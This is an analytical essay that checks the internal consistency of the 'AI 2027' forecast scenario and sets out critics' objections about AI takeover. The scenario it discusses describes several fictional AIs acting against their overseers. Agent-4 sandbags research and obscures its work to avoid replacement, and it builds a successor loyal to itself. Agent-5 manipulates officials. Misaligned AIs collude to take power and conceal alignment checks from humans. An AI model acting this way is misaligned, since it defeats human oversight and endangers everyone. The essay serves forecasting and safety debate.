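The steps add up to 9.7 months by this calculation and nine months in the story. The last step fits worst, since OpenBrain completes it in about half the calculated time. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the story. They explain that they kept adjusting their forecasts after fixing the story's dates.

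The close match is weak evidence because AI 2027's forecast of these steps uses much the same method. The match mainly confirms that the forecast's sums are correct and that the story follows it. OpenBrain's multiplier in March is 4 in the story but 5 in the forecast. Starting from 4 lengthens the first step to 4.8 months, which is even closer to the story's five months.

The calculated time is proportional to the human-only time, which is a guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the human-only time, if the step takes any time at all, goes up to ten years. At ten years, the step would last 12 months instead of 4.2, and OpenBrain would get its superhuman researcher in March 2028. A story with that date would pass the check just as well. Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimate of the step, with a combined median of 0.55 years (about 6.6 months).

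The multipliers are uncertain too. Kokotajlo and Lifland used three methods to estimate the multiplier for a superhuman researcher. Two relied on surveys of AI researchers and gave 26 and 24. The third multiplied the speedups from each way such an AI would help and gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. With 417 in place of 25, the step would take less than two months. They call their figure of 5 for the superhuman coder "just a guess".

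*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a software developer's list of objections, includes one that can be checked against the table. In June 2027 of the story, most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. The developer objects that AI this good would require earlier software that raised productivity to at least 300%, not 150%. But the 150% figure is for early 2026, and the multiplier is already 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March, so the story meets this condition. The developer also thinks the June scene belongs decades later, but that is an external objection and can't be settled with the table.

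### DeepCent's lag

The calendar lag is the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level. In August, DeepCent's AI has a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain's AI had in June. The lag is therefore two months, as in the story.

It should also be possible to work out the lag from DeepCent's slower pace. Suppose the leader's accumulated research doubles every d months, and the follower has done a fraction f of it. A follower with half as much research stands where the leader stood one doubling ago, and a follower with a quarter stands where the leader stood two doublings ago. In general:

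lag = d × log₂(1/f)

OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25 between June and August, which is 1.32 doublings in two months, or one every 1.5 months. If its accumulated research grows at the same rate, a rival that has done half as much lags by 1.5 months. Adding up OpenBrain's research since February, when the theft gave both companies the same model, gives a lag of 1.6 months. Both estimates are near the two-month lag in the story.

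"Half the pace" is only approximate, though. DeepCent's multiplier of 10 is 40% of OpenBrain's 25, and with f at 40% the formula gives 2.0 months. Even 40% may be too high, because Kokotajlo and Lifland define a rival's multiplier as the speed-up its AI would provide with OpenBrain's staff and computing power. DeepCent has less computing power, so its actual pace should be lower than its multiplier suggests.

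How much lower depends on another of their guesses, that frontier researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work at 40% of the speed. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, researchers with half the computing power would work at about 76% of the speed. DeepCent's pace would then be 76% of 40%, or about 30% of OpenBrain's, and the formula would give a lag of 2.6 months. "Half the pace" therefore fits only if the authors used the multiplier more loosely in the story than in the forecast.

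The guess about computing power also lets us test how the lag changes over time. Suppose DeepCent makes the same discoveries as OpenBrain in the same order, but computing power limits it to 76% of OpenBrain's speed at the same stage. Each month it makes the progress that took OpenBrain 0.76 months, so it falls another 0.24 months behind. In the main text, almost all of China's computing power works for DeepCent, but the figures in a footnote add up to only 75%. At 75%, DeepCent would work at about 68% of OpenBrain's speed and fall another 0.32 months behind each month.

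DeepCent starts level with OpenBrain in February, so by August it should be between 1.4 and 1.9 months behind. It also needs about a month to get Agent-2 running efficiently, which brings the lag close to the two months in the story. From August to November, the lag should grow from two months to between 2.7 and 3.0 months. In the race ending, it is three months in November.

This result is stronger evidence of consistency than the match between the milestones and the forecast, because it connects the date of the theft, the computing shares, the survey-based guess and the lags, which come from different parts of the scenario. The check leaves out espionage, which would have helped DeepCent keep up until August, when the White House catches the last Chinese spy.

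### Calendar lag and research gap

The research gap is the distance between the companies, measured in months of research at the unaided human pace. The calendar lag can shrink while this gap grows, as happens in AI 2027.

In mid-2026, DeepCent is six months behind and OpenBrain's multiplier is about 1.5, so the gap is about nine months of research. In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind, but OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 over those two months and averaged about 16.4, so the gap is about 33 months of research.

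| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | Calendar lag | Research gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | about 1.5 | 6 months | 9 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 2 months | 33 months |
| September 2027 | 50 | 2 months | 56 months |
| October 2027 | 70 | 2 months | 96 months |
| November 2027, race ending | 250 | 3 months | 237 months |

These gaps assume that the multiplier grows exponentially between the dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues give 70 as Agent-4's speed-up in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland give 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher, which OpenBrain has in November.

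The November row provides another check on the milestones. Between August and November, OpenBrain does 237 months of research, or nearly 20 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this step would take people 19 years.

If a leader's research doubles at a steady rate, a follower with a constant fraction of that research stays the same number of months behind, and the research gap doubles along with the research. But OpenBrain's growth speeds up after August, when its multiplier doubles in a single month. At that rate, a rival with half of OpenBrain's research would be only one month behind. AI 2027 puts DeepCent two months behind in September, which implies a multiplier of about 16, a third of OpenBrain's. DeepCent must therefore be losing ground, which fits the August chapter, where new export controls make the gap "more likely to lengthen than shorten".

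The research gap is useful for measuring how much OpenBrain has discovered that DeepCent has not, and the calendar lag for estimating roughly how soon DeepCent could make the same discoveries. DeepCent also has AI to help it, so a 33-month gap in August does not mean that it needs 33 months to catch up.

### Whether the officials' fear makes sense

In August 2027, the White House believes it must keep developing more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. In September and October, people inside OpenBrain argue against shutting down Agent-4 because DeepCent is just two months behind. A critic could object that people with a lead of 33 to 96 months of research have little reason to be afraid.

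Their fear fits the story better when judged by how long OpenBrain could stop without losing its lead. If OpenBrain stopped completely in August, DeepCent would need two months to catch up at OpenBrain's earlier speed, or 2.6 to 3.0 months given its smaller supply of computing power. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 until it has finished its tests and understands what is going wrong, which could easily take more than three months. The leaders therefore have a reason to fear an open-ended pause despite the large research gap.

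They have much less reason to reject a short pause. By the same calculation, a complete one-month stop would shorten OpenBrain's two-month lead by 0.7 to 0.8 months. A pause with a fixed end date would be an obvious compromise, but the CEO proposes extra safety training and monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed. In the race ending, the lead is three months by November and a one-month pause would hurt OpenBrain even less, yet its leaders tell the President that they shouldn't stop while they are winning. This weakens the story's behavioural consistency, and readers might try to explain it in several ways.

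The officials could fear another theft, which would wipe out a lead of any size. The text supports this well, since the government tightens security and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees. But the government also catches the last spy through the wiretaps in August, so the danger should be smaller afterwards. Fear of theft is also a better reason to guard the models than to race ahead, because a more advanced model is worth more to a thief.

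The officials may instead be misjudging the gap. Progress has repeatedly surprised them, and they still find superintelligence hard to take seriously. But the two-month lag isn't their error, because the narrator also states it as fact. The text gives little reason to think a better estimate would have changed their minds.

The best-supported explanation is that both sides expect small differences in AI to matter greatly in war. Defence officials ask whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", and China's leaders worry about the same thing. If being slightly behind could mean military defeat, even a small chance of losing the lead is frightening. But AI 2027 doesn't specify whether the six months are calendar months or months of unaided research. The United States has more than five times that lead by August 2027 when measured in research months, but its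 lead never reaches six calendar months that year. Officials who measured in research months could therefore conclude that they had already won.

The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario adds that the OpenBrain leaders and senior defence officials who make the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down. That motive explains their refusal of a short pause better than fear of China does, and people who had it might well cite China as their reason. It also makes the story less surprising, because the decision-makers need not have miscalculated.

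The characters' mood also changes in line with the research gap. In November of the race ending, the gap is almost 20 years, and the committee that oversees OpenBrain is jubilant and sees a decisive moment to beat China.

Later in the race ending, the AIs' own behavior is harder to explain. In 2028, Agent-5, OpenBrain's superintelligent model, makes a deal with DeepCent-2, which is only "mildly superhuman" early that year. AI 2027 describes Agent-4 as somewhat superhuman in September 2027, so DeepCent-2 seems to be at least four months behind. By the forecast's multipliers, OpenBrain's AI does research between September and December alone that would take about 87 years without AI help. The two AIs still agree on a compromise in which the successor they design serves both, although an AI with such an advantage might be expected to take everything. AI 2027 explains that Agent-5 cares more about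 reliability than speed and would rather not risk a fight. It doesn't say how the AIs divide the gains, so readers can't check whether the terms reflect the difference in strength.

### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 in October 2027 and trains Safer-1, whose reasoning humans can read. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain had already passed a 20-fold speedup between July and August.

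DeepCent was two months behind in October, so according to the table its AI should have had the 25-fold speed-up that OpenBrain had in August. If a lack of computing power had slowed DeepCent down since August, the speed-up would have been between 19-fold and 20-fold. Either way, DeepCent's AI would be about as good at research as Safer-1, or better. But in the November chapter the gap is only "narrowing", and OpenBrain is looking for a way to protect its lead.

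OpenBrain still has Agent-4's discoveries and about twice as much computing power as DeepCent. With equally good AI, the extra computing power would make its research about 1.3 times as fast as DeepCent's. The word "lead" therefore makes sense for the whole research effort, but OpenBrain no longer clearly leads in the AI it is using.

The President then has the five leading American rivals sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times China's 10%. If Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about computing power is right, OpenBrain would do research about 1.9 times as fast as DeepCent if the two had equally good AI. By these numbers, OpenBrain could hardly give up Agent-4 and be confident of staying ahead without this purchase or something like it.

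### Loose dates

Some of the story's dates are imprecise, but this doesn't affect the race. In July 2027, other American companies release AI that approaches OpenBrain's "automated coder from January". But OpenBrain doesn't have a superhuman coder until March. If the phrase refers to Agent-2, which in January was almost as good as the best human research engineers, the companies are six months behind. If it refers to the superhuman coder, they are four months behind. Both figures fall within the three-to-nine-month lag that AI 2027 gives for OpenBrain's competitors.

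*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* points out another timing error. OpenBrain releases a cheap version of its superhuman coder in July, and in the same chapter gamers are enjoying polished games that took a month to make. If developers made the games with the new model, they could not have finished them until August. Moving the sentence about the games to the next chapter would fix this.

### What the checks leave open

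AI 2027's milestone dates and DeepCent's lag pass the consistency check, although the last milestone comes too quickly. The check raises doubts about the phrase "half the pace", the leaders' failure to consider a short pause, and the lead OpenBrain still has after switching to Safer-1. If Dean's figures are right, the footnote on OpenBrain's chips is wrong.

None of the calculations tests the scenario's starting points. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and calculate the later milestones from that date. If it arrived in 2031, the same multipliers and human-only times would produce the same gaps between milestones. Their revised forecast, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model did, in large part because they now expect smaller speed-ups before that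 point. The checks took those speed-ups, the 1.5 and 3 at the top of the first table, as given.

AI 2027 also assumes the size of OpenBrain's lead. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, has two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. With AI 2027's multipliers, a one-month lag in August would be a research gap of about 20 months instead of 33. That race could be just as consistent, but OpenBrain could pause for only half as long before a rival caught up.

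## The case that a contradiction defeats the forecast

If a story contains two statements that can't both be true, events can't unfold exactly as it describes. A critic who finds such a contradiction can accept every premise about how fast AI improves and still reject the story. Several critics have argued this way against AI 2027's race ending, in which misaligned AI systems take control and kill almost everyone by 2030.

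How much a contradiction damages a forecast depends on the smallest change to the story that would remove it, such as adding a sentence, changing a date or dropping a premise. If the ending still follows after that change, the contradiction was only a flaw in how the story was told. Otherwise, the critic has found something that the forecast depends on.

### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin objects that the scenario gives the benefits of superhuman AI so overwhelmingly to one side. As he reads the scenario, the leading AI gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's capabilities stay roughly where they were. He calls this incompatible with the scenario's own infographic, in which cancer and ageing are cured by 2029 even in the ending where everyone dies. He leaves aside whether superhuman AI will arrive by 2027, although he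 expects it later, and whether it is dangerous by default.

He reasons that such advanced technology should help defenders too. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters. AI 2027 describes a more advanced economy than today's, so the defences aren't unrealistic just because governments are now slow and many offices still use paper. They also don't have to be perfect. An AI in a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

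Buterin sets three conditions for this to work:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control all of them.
- The leading AI can't disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them.
- It doesn't control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He thinks the condition on physical security could go either way, and that people give up on the other two too easily. Developers could use AI to find and remove bugs before releasing their software. He argues that if millions of superintelligent copies can't produce secure code, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. To resist persuasion, people could have their own AI, slightly less capable than the persuader but loyal to them. It might be enough if the politicians, officials and programmers who make the key decisions had one.

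The objection has four steps:

1. By 2029, the world has technology that can cure most diseases and build things extremely fast.
2. Technology this powerful could also protect people from an attack.
3. Someone who wants to protect people controls enough of it to do so.
4. People therefore have strong defences by 2030, which the ending denies.

The text of Kokotajlo and colleagues' race ending includes cures for most diseases in late 2029, so deleting the infographic wouldn't remove the first step. The second step is plausible. But the third is Buterin's addition, and it conflicts with the story. The American military puts Agent-5, OpenBrain's superintelligent model, into its forces and its weapons industry in 2028. A year later, Consensus-1 replaces the American and Chinese systems and "has no rival". By 2030 it has captured government and the media. Buterin's conditions on physical security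 and information therefore both fail, and nobody who wants to defend humanity has an AI that could do it.

The point about secure code has the same weakness. OpenBrain puts Agent-4, the model before Agent-5, in charge of its cybersecurity in September 2027. A misaligned AI could write excellent code for the systems it controls and leave flaws in everyone else's.

Buterin comes close to conceding this. He writes that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even somewhat keeps up. AI 2027 describes that kind of world, so his real disagreement is about whether it would come about.

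### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo answered that he didn't see the contradiction. He said the scenario's race ending didn't cover what happens to other AI companies, but he imagined OpenBrain, DeepCent and their AIs absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors during 2028. Almost all the new technology would then come from two groups of misaligned AIs. If the two groups could agree, they could shut out everyone else.

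He also said that nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Academics or a small company might find out in 2028, but by then it would be too late, and OpenBrain's AI could hold them back with regulation or distractions. DeepCent might have an AI that could check what Agent-5 tells American officials, but American leaders wouldn't trust it, and it is misaligned too because DeepCent raced as hard as OpenBrain.

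Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the story, which the authors were under pressure to keep short and simple. He also agreed that good defences might prevent a sudden, total victory, but he did not agree that they would stop the AI from winning. France, for example, could protect its power grid against superintelligent hackers and still lose to an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies.

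The concession matters more for extinction than for the loss of human control. Consensus-1 waits unusually long before it turns on humanity because it wants to succeed reliably. Buterin's argument about deterrence suggests that it would have a reason to wait even longer if it expected a messy war. Humans would stay alive in the meantime, but Consensus-1 would still be in charge.

In the comments under Kokotajlo's post, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people would build the defences even if they could. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared, and noted that even Covid-19 hadn't led to massive investment in preventive defences. His examples show that useful defences often go unbuilt, but they are weaker evidence about a world in which robots make defences cheap to build.

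### Whether six months is too far behind

Kokotajlo agreed that if a rival company did have an aligned superintelligence, it could build countermeasures to any particular attack quickly enough. But he feared it would lose if it were six months behind, because the leading AI might think of a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeover risks, replied that building large-scale physical infrastructure and carrying out an AI takeover both take years, so a six-month delay "seems fine".

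The scenario's figures partly support Davidson. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027, and Consensus-1 attacks in mid-2030, about 30 months later. A company six months behind would reach superintelligence in June 2028 and have about 24 months to build defences. The robot economy doubles in a year or less. If the defenders' economy followed the same curve six months later, it would be 71% as large as the attacker's with a doubling time of one year, and half as large with a doubling time of six months. An economy of that size could be enough to equip a lot of buildings.

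The gap in thinking is much larger. In the six months to mid-2028, the Agent-5 collective does a century of thinking. A rival six months behind would lack the results, which makes Kokotajlo's fear of an unforeseen strategy easier to understand. Whether the rival could survive the delay therefore depends on whether factories or ideas limit an attack more, and checking the story for consistency can't settle that.

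Politics also counts against Davidson's argument. In the story, December 2027 is "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of staying in control. A rival that reached superintelligence the following June would have two years to build, but it would need the cooperation of officials who already relied on Agent-5 for advice.

Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier while AI was rapidly improving itself. But at least one would also need an aligned AI, and he expected aligning it to delay a company by more than three months. A company that started one month behind and spent three extra months on alignment would be four months behind. Davidson took Buterin's argument as a reason not to merge the companies into a single project. If defenders can still succeed when somewhat behind, it may be enough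 for one of several companies to solve alignment.

### Whether the AI could hide what it withholds

Another commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out that in AI 2027 all the defensive technology would have to come from AIs in one coalition. Those AIs could fail to produce whatever would block a takeover, or produce a poor version of it.

Davidson doubted that the AI could hold back its best ideas for defences without being detected. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI missed a great idea that the experts had found, the employees would have evidence of misalignment and could train the AI to stop holding back.

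Kokotajlo compared this to the public's relationship with OpenAI. Most people don't want the company to gain unaccountable power, but few treat its failure to pursue the best governance reforms as proof of bad intentions. OpenBrain's AI could likewise run many impressive defence projects and neglect only those that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden objected that OpenBrain has far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. He thought that demands for defences from the whole company would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepted this and said he had been imagining leaders who trust the AI and a few lower-level employees who don't.

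The story only partly supports that picture. In October 2027, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, so four members are worried enough to vote against it. Agent-5 later wins the committee over by arranging for reassuring evidence to appear. Before that, it would have been in character for the four to demand a test like Davidson's, but nobody in the story proposes one. Adding a sentence in which they run the test and Agent-4 passes could fix this.

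Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, identified a related difficulty. The AIs have to keep humans from discovering how to check whether an AI is aligned, even after the AIs have learned to do so themselves. He thought a superintelligence could probably manage this, but that it might seriously constrain an AI that was only somewhat superhuman. Agent-4 is in that position in October 2027, when it protects its research by giving needlessly confusing explanations.

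### Why Agent-4 would build its own successor

In the post *AI-2027 Response*, Gatlen objects that the AIs in the story act against their own interests. Agent-4 faces the same problem as the humans who made it. If it builds Agent-5 without being sure that Agent-5 shares its goals, it gives up control to a system it can't trust. Gatlen expects Agent-4 to stall, perhaps by writing code better than Agent-3's but worse than its own best, until pressure from a competitor like DeepCent forces it to build Agent-5.

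Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipated much of this. Their Agent-4 holds back research that would lead to its replacement and works on a successor aligned to Agent-4. It simplifies the task by leaving most questions about its own values open and giving Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. It creates Agent-5 by untangling and rewriting its own circuits, and OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running as one of the systems that monitor Agent-5. Agent-4 therefore risks much less than an employee who is dismissed after training a replacement.

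Gatlen gives a 7.4% chance that Agent-4 could align its successor well enough in the month between October and November 2027. But Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies at 60 times human speed, so each copy has the equivalent of five years to think in that month. By the multipliers in the scenario and its supplement, OpenBrain does almost 12 years' worth of algorithmic research in the same time. Someone can still believe that alignment is too hard to solve with that much effort, but then they disagree with the scenario about alignment rather than showing that it contradicts itself.

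Gatlen's other estimates, which the post describes as intuition, are also less damaging to the forecast than they seem. Gatlen gives a 21.3% chance that Agent-4 would at least believe the alignment was good enough and, if it didn't, a 58.2% chance that stalling or sabotage would delay Agent-5 by three months or more. The overall chance of such a delay from this cause is therefore 0.787 × 0.582, or about 46%, which is slightly less likely than not.

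The schedule does have a weakness here. OpenBrain takes three months to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, but by the forecast's figures, this step should take 3.6 months even if no work is withheld. Agent-4 withholds some of its work for part of that time, with no visible effect on progress. The authors could say that it withholds only a small part, or they could move Agent-5's arrival to early 2028.

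A later date would give OpenBrain's safety team more time to confirm that Agent-4 is misaligned, and Gatlen thinks a delay could lead to a better outcome. The delay wouldn't automatically let DeepCent overtake OpenBrain, since DeepCent's misaligned AI would have the same reason to distrust its own successor.

### The bargain between unequal AIs

Gatlen also doubts the 2029 deal in which Agent-5 and the much weaker DeepCent-2 design Consensus-1 as a compromise between their goals. Gatlen mostly accepts that both AIs would want a deal, because the weaker one could still persuade its government to threaten American laboratories or bomb data centres. In Gatlen's example, a fight has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control. If each AI values a share of the future in proportion to its size, Agent-5 should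 accept any share above 40% and DeepCent-2 any share above 10%, so a 70–30 split would suit both. The range of splits that both would accept is always as wide as the chance of mutual destruction. If Agent-5 had a 90% chance of winning and DeepCent-2 had 5%, Agent-5 would accept only a share above 90%, but a deal would still be possible.

Enforcing the agreement is harder, because DeepCent-2 has to check that Agent-5 hasn't secretly designed the joint successor to serve only itself. Gatlen compares this to the economics of used cars, where buyers who can't judge quality expect to be cheated. Combining two sets of values may also take too long, because a model's values are not stored in one place where another AI could copy them. Gatlen suggests that a lottery might be simpler, with an 80% chance that the AIs delete DeepCent-2 and a 20% chance that they delete Agent-5. The lottery would double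 each AI's chance of taking control compared with a fight, but the AIs would still need someone to carry out the deletion.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their own method of enforcement, in which the AIs co-design a successor bound to obey the treaty. Both countries gradually replace their old systems with it while monitoring each other. If one side breaks the agreement when 30% of the systems have been replaced, it has to fight both its opponent and the new systems in its own territory.

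This works between unequal AIs if the successor is honest. Suppose Agent-5 starts with a strength of 2 and DeepCent-2 with 1. If Agent-5 cheats at the 30% stage, it has 1.4 left and faces the 0.6 it gave up plus the 1 on DeepCent-2's side, or 1.6 in total. The exchange makes DeepCent-2 safer, since Agent-5 would have had 2 against 1 before it. But if the successor secretly works for Agent-5, the new systems on both sides fight for Agent-5, giving it 2.3 against DeepCent-2's 0.7.

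The deal therefore depends on whether the weaker AI can inspect the stronger one's work. The story mentions joint design and the motto "trust, but verify", but it doesn't explain how DeepCent-2 can detect deception by a far more capable AI. Checking a design may take less ability than producing it, or DeepCent-2 may improve a lot between early 2028, when it is only mildly superhuman, and the deal in 2029.

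DeepCent-2 could also have turned to humans for help. Under Kokotajlo's post, Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would side with a group of humans and expose the others. He wrote that humans can back their promises with laws and courts, whereas AIs that plan to seize power by lying have little reason to trust each other. Finnveden replied that humans were unlikely to offer an AI a large share of all future resources. He added that the AIs could arrange for each to keep some power over the others after the takeover, so they wouldn't need to rely on promises. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals, while humans might fail to.

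In AI 2027, DeepCent-2 would have had a receptive audience for a warning about Agent-5. In November 2027, China's leader is already so frightened of misalignment that he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. DeepCent-2 may stay silent because a warning would draw attention to its own misalignment, but AI 2027 leaves readers to infer this.

### The missing American companies

Gatlen alleges that the scenario treats OpenBrain's competitors inconsistently. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, has defended the focus on a single American company by arguing that a small lead in time becomes a big gap in capabilities during an intelligence explosion. Gatlen asks why, if this is true, DeepCent remains a close competitor while companies like Anthropic and Google DeepMind are left out.

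By summer, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, while the other American companies are about four to six months behind. The theft of Agent-2 explains part of this difference, since no American company gets the same help.

The treatment of leaks is harder to defend. In May 2027, many of OpenBrain's research secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and its employees live and go to parties with people who work for other AI companies. A spy passes these secrets to Beijing, but the story doesn't show them helping any company in San Francisco. American competitors with the same secrets should have caught up at least a little. The authors could reply that the secrets are of limited use without Agent-3 to apply them, or that the companies do catch up but remain too far behind to matter.

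Both replies leave the companies in existence, but the race ending doesn't mention them after the summer of 2027. The companies are the most obvious source of the second-strongest AI that Buterin's defences need. A repair that explains their disappearance would therefore also answer much of his objection.

### Sorting the objections by their repairs

The objections fall into three groups. The first is contradictions, where two claims in the story can't both be true. The second is missing reasons, where the claims can all be true, but only if something else happened that the story leaves out. The third is disagreements about the world, where the story includes a reason but the critic doesn't believe it. The table sorts the objections above, along with two small errors in AI 2027's dates and figures, into these groups.

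| Objection | Group | Smallest repair | Does the race ending survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A footnote gives OpenBrain far more chips than the compute forecast allows | Contradiction | Correct the figure | Yes |
| Games that took a month to make appear in the month their coding tool comes out | Contradiction, if developers used that tool | Move the sentence to the next month | Yes |
| Nobody has defences although technology has advanced enormously | Missing reason | Say how OpenBrain's competitors disappear in 2028 | Yes, though the final attack may be messier |
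| A defender six months behind could still protect people | Disagreement about the world | None needed for consistency | Only if Davidson is wrong, or no such defender exists |
| Agent-4 couldn't align Agent-5 in a month | Disagreement about the world | None needed; a later date would meet the objection | Yes, unless humans use the extra time to stop Agent-4 |
| Agent-4 holds back research without slowing progress | Missing reason | Say how little it withholds | Yes |
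| DeepCent-2 can't check Agent-5's work | Missing reason | Say how it checks | Yes; without the deal, an AI still takes over if either one wins |

The contradictions are easy to repair and hardly affect the plot. The objections that could change the ending are disagreements about the world, or become such disagreements once someone supplies the missing reason. For example, Buterin could accept that a merger would remove OpenBrain's competitors and still think a merger is unlikely.

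A repair also has to fit the rest of the story. The sentence about competitors might say that the government merges them into OpenBrain in 2028. The story partly prepares for this, because the White House draws up plans in August 2027 to seize the trailing companies' data centres, and by December Agent-5 has begun advising powerful officials. But the President earlier decided against nationalisation after advisers warned that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Gatlen adds that Google, Meta and xAI have enough political influence to stop the government from favouring a single company. The story would need to explain why the President changed his mind, and it already makes one reason available, which is persuasion by Agent-5.

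AI 2027 could instead keep the competitors, as the AI Futures Project's later scenario does with two close American rivals. If one of them had a trustworthy AI before the end of 2027, officials could ask it to check Agent-4's work while they were still able to shut Agent-4 down, and the race ending might then fail. If every company's AI were misaligned, the competitors would make little difference. Demski thinks Buterin's defences need power to be spread much more widely than in AI 2027. He says it isn't clear that even hundreds or thousands of top companies would achieve this, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data.

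## The case that a coherent story misleads

A story with no contradictions can still mislead readers. The parts of a coherent story are consistent and support one another, as when one event causes the next or a motive explains a decision. Psychological experiments suggest that people take this support as a sign that the whole story is likely, even though adding a part can never make a story more probable. Repairing the inconsistencies in AI 2027 could therefore make readers more confident in it than the evidence justifies.

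### How details change judgements

Two things together can't be more probable than either one alone (the conjunction rule). Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge otherwise. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist, and 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

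Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To test this, the psychologists asked another 119 students to rate each statement on a scale, which gave them no reason to read it that way. Of these, 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training in statistics helped, since only 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake. Doctors made it even about medicine. When internists ranked the symptoms a patient might have by likelihood, an average of 91% judged an unlikely symptom less likely than the combination of that symptom and a typical one.

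The mistake depends on the description of Linda. When Tversky and Kahneman called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule. People also obeyed it when details clashed, judging it less likely that a man called Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby than that either is true alone. Clashing details therefore give readers a sensible reason to doubt a story. A writer who removes the clashes removes that reason but keeps the details that make the story persuasive.

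Causal links make a story especially persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more likely that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. In another version, the combined statement paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., so age no longer helped to explain the heart attack. Only 29% of 90 students made the mistake in that version.

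Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. In one group, 23% ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee above the possibility that he was a drug addict. In the other group, the first possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% ranked it above drug addiction. The version with the motive excludes killings for any other reason, so it is less likely than the version without one.

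AI 2027 includes many such motives. OpenBrain's leaders keep Agent-4 running because DeepCent is two months behind, and Agent-4 designs its successor to protect itself. An outline with only the line "the company ignored the warnings" could be wrong in fewer ways, but readers might find it harder to believe.

### The forecasters and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman also tested whether the same thing happens with forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in 1983. That July they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric means of their estimates, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.

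| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries completely suspend relations: 0.47% |
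| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and American consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

Tversky and Kahneman explain that people find it more natural to ask how likely a break in relations would be if Russia invaded than to ask how likely both events are. Suppose an invasion has a 2% chance, and a break in relations has a 20% chance if Russia invades. The probability of both is 0.4%, but someone who starts from the 20% may not adjust it down far enough.

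The two groups' estimates can't both be right, although no forecaster contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. If an invasion followed by a break has a probability of 0.47%, then a break for any reason must be at least that likely, and the group that judged it alone was too low by a factor of at least 3.4. The other possibility is that the group that read about Poland was too high. The experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

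Scenario forecasts could still be defended. Thinking about the invasion may have helped the forecasters see a route to a break that they would otherwise have missed, in which case the story improved their judgement. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

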